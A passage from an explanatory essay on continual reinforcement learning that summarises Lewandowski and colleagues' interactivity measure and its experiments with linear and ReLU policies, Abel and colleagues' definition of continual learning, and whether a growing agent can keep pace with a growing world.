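The best of these plans is one that the frozen copy predicts badly but the learning copy can quickly learn to predict. But once the guess has reached 1, staying at 1 scores zero. The agent then has to switch to another value, for instance −1, where four actions would score about 10.7.

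Under this measure, an agent does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops changing, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing, the predictor may learn to forecast it, which lowers the score. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) had set out two criteria for artificial test worlds that pose the problem of a small agent in a big world. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that their measure meets both, since finite capacity limits every agent and it is never optimal to stop learning. The agent that repeats its list forever does well on the original measure but scores zero on this one if the predictor has learned the list, so the two measures can differ on what counts as adapting.

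### Agents that watch only themselves

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the method on an agent with no outside world. Its only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy turned each action into the next. The agent looked ten steps ahead. The predictor was linear, meaning it only multiplied the numbers by adjustable weights and added them up. For the policy, they compared linear networks with ReLU networks, using up to four layers. ReLU networks set negative intermediate values to zero, which lets them represent much more complicated rules.

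The ReLU network could not sustain its interactivity, and its actions ended up with no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions rose and fell in a wave whose pattern kept changing, so a fixed linear predictor could follow it only briefly, while a learning one could follow it for longer. Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly, while making it deeper raised it a lot and made it oscillate more. Lewandowski and colleagues show these gains as curves, without exact figures.

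The effect of depth is surprising because extra layers don't let a linear network compute anything new. Multiplying by 2, then 3, then 0.5 is the same as multiplying by 3 once. But depth does affect how fast the network changes. If each of four multipliers grows by 10 per cent, their product grows by 46 per cent. Lewandowski and colleagues also attribute the gain to faster change. Their experiment therefore shows that an agent can use more computing resources to adapt faster, even when those resources give it no more policies to choose from.

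The ReLU network may have failed partly because of the training method. Calculating how to adjust a four-layer policy over ten simulated steps is like training a 40-layer network, which can be unstable. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the computation required rises steeply when the network and the horizon grow together. They did not test whether agents that do well on this task also adapt well to an outside world.

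### Change for its own sake

Interactivity can reward change that serves no other purpose, although pure noise earns nothing. The agent with the simple predictor could switch between 1 and −1 forever, staying at each value long enough for the prediction to adjust, and earn points at every switch without doing anything new. This would stop working if the predictor could remember the whole cycle.

Pursuing interactivity can also conflict with an ordinary goal such as earning points. On the original machine, "always up" earns half a point per press and has no interactivity. The patternless list with the highest interactivity has about as many down presses as up presses, so it earns a quarter of a point per press.

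Lewandowski and colleagues accept that interactivity differs from other goals that researchers have given to agents without external rewards. A curious agent tries to improve its model of the world, but an interactivity-seeking agent does not aim for an accurate model. Empowerment rewards an agent for control over the future, which interactivity does not directly measure. Active inference favours predictable situations, while interactivity discourages simple ones.

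They suggest using interactivity as an additional reward to encourage exploration while the agent pursues another goal. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including behaviour that maximises ordinary reward. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the linear network did better on interactivity than the ReLU network. No linear network, however deep, can learn the rule "press up if exactly one of two lights is on", but a small ReLU network can.

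### The best agents may never settle

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) describe endless adaptation while keeping the ordinary notion of reward. The designer picks a set of basic policies, called a basis. For a neural network, each setting of its weights would be one basic policy. A learning rule switches between these policies as the agent gains experience. The agent learns continually if it never settles on one of them for good.

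The best agents are those with the highest performance v in the environment e, among all the agents Λ available to the designer:

$$\Lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}v(\lambda,e)$$

Performance can be any bounded score, such as average reward. The problem is a continual reinforcement learning problem if every agent in Λ* keeps switching forever.

Suppose only one of two buttons gives a point, and at each step there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the buttons swap roles. The basis contains "always up" and "always down", which each average 0.5. An agent that stays with a button while it gives points, and changes when it doesn't, averages 0.999. Swaps come without warning, so this agent is optimal even though it never settles on one button.

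Abel and colleagues tested a richer version of this problem. Their agent moved around a grid that switched at random between ten layouts, each with its own walls and rewards, again with a 0.1 per cent chance at each step. They compared a learner that always gave the same weight to new experience with one that gradually reduced this weight to zero. Over 250 runs, the one that kept learning earned more reward on average, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

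Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the rule "stay after a payment, otherwise change" were itself one of the basic policies, the optimal agent in the two-button example would count as settled from the first step, even though it would press the same buttons. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual problem stops being one under some other basis. *Position* (2026) notes that changing the learning rule can have the same effect. Abel and colleagues argue that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice of basis.

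Their definition also assumes that a best agent exists, which a bounded score does not guarantee. For example, if an agent names a number n and receives 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always score higher. Still, the two-button example shows that an agent can adapt forever while acting optimally. So an argument like Kaarel's, that a growing mind never reaches a final state, does not show that such a mind never acts optimally.

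### A fixed limit and a growing agent

The growth argument needs more than a world larger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues show that every agent has a limit and that a larger agent has a higher one. But no agent in their model grows, and they do not compare how fast options multiply with how fast an agent can search them.

If α stays at 0.1, the agent from their proof achieves at least about a tenth of the maximum for its size, however large it is. Their bounds therefore allow an agent to maintain its share of the maximum as it gets larger, though its shortfall in bits may grow.

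However, the proof does not account for the time the agent needs to compute, only for its memory. To achieve 100 bits of interactivity with two buttons, the agent must look at least about 100 presses ahead, and there are about 10^30 possible sequences of that length. Each extra press doubles the number. An agent that has to act while the world keeps moving could not check them all, so slow search could still keep a larger agent further below its maximum. The theorem does not establish whether faster methods would prevent this.

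The experiment also comes closer to Kaarel's picture because the agent observes only its own actions, so everything it has to learn comes from changes in its own policy. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the task becomes more complex as the learning algorithm does, much as Kaarel expects the world to grow along with the mind. A real agent would also have to learn how to use its new capacity. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) makes this point about long-lived agents, which would have to adapt both to the world and to computing power that may become cheaper and more plentiful.

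Testing the growth argument in this setting would require comparing each network's score with the best possible score for its size. Deeper linear networks sustain more interactivity, but without those maximum scores the curves do not show whether the deeper networks are closer to their limits or further away.
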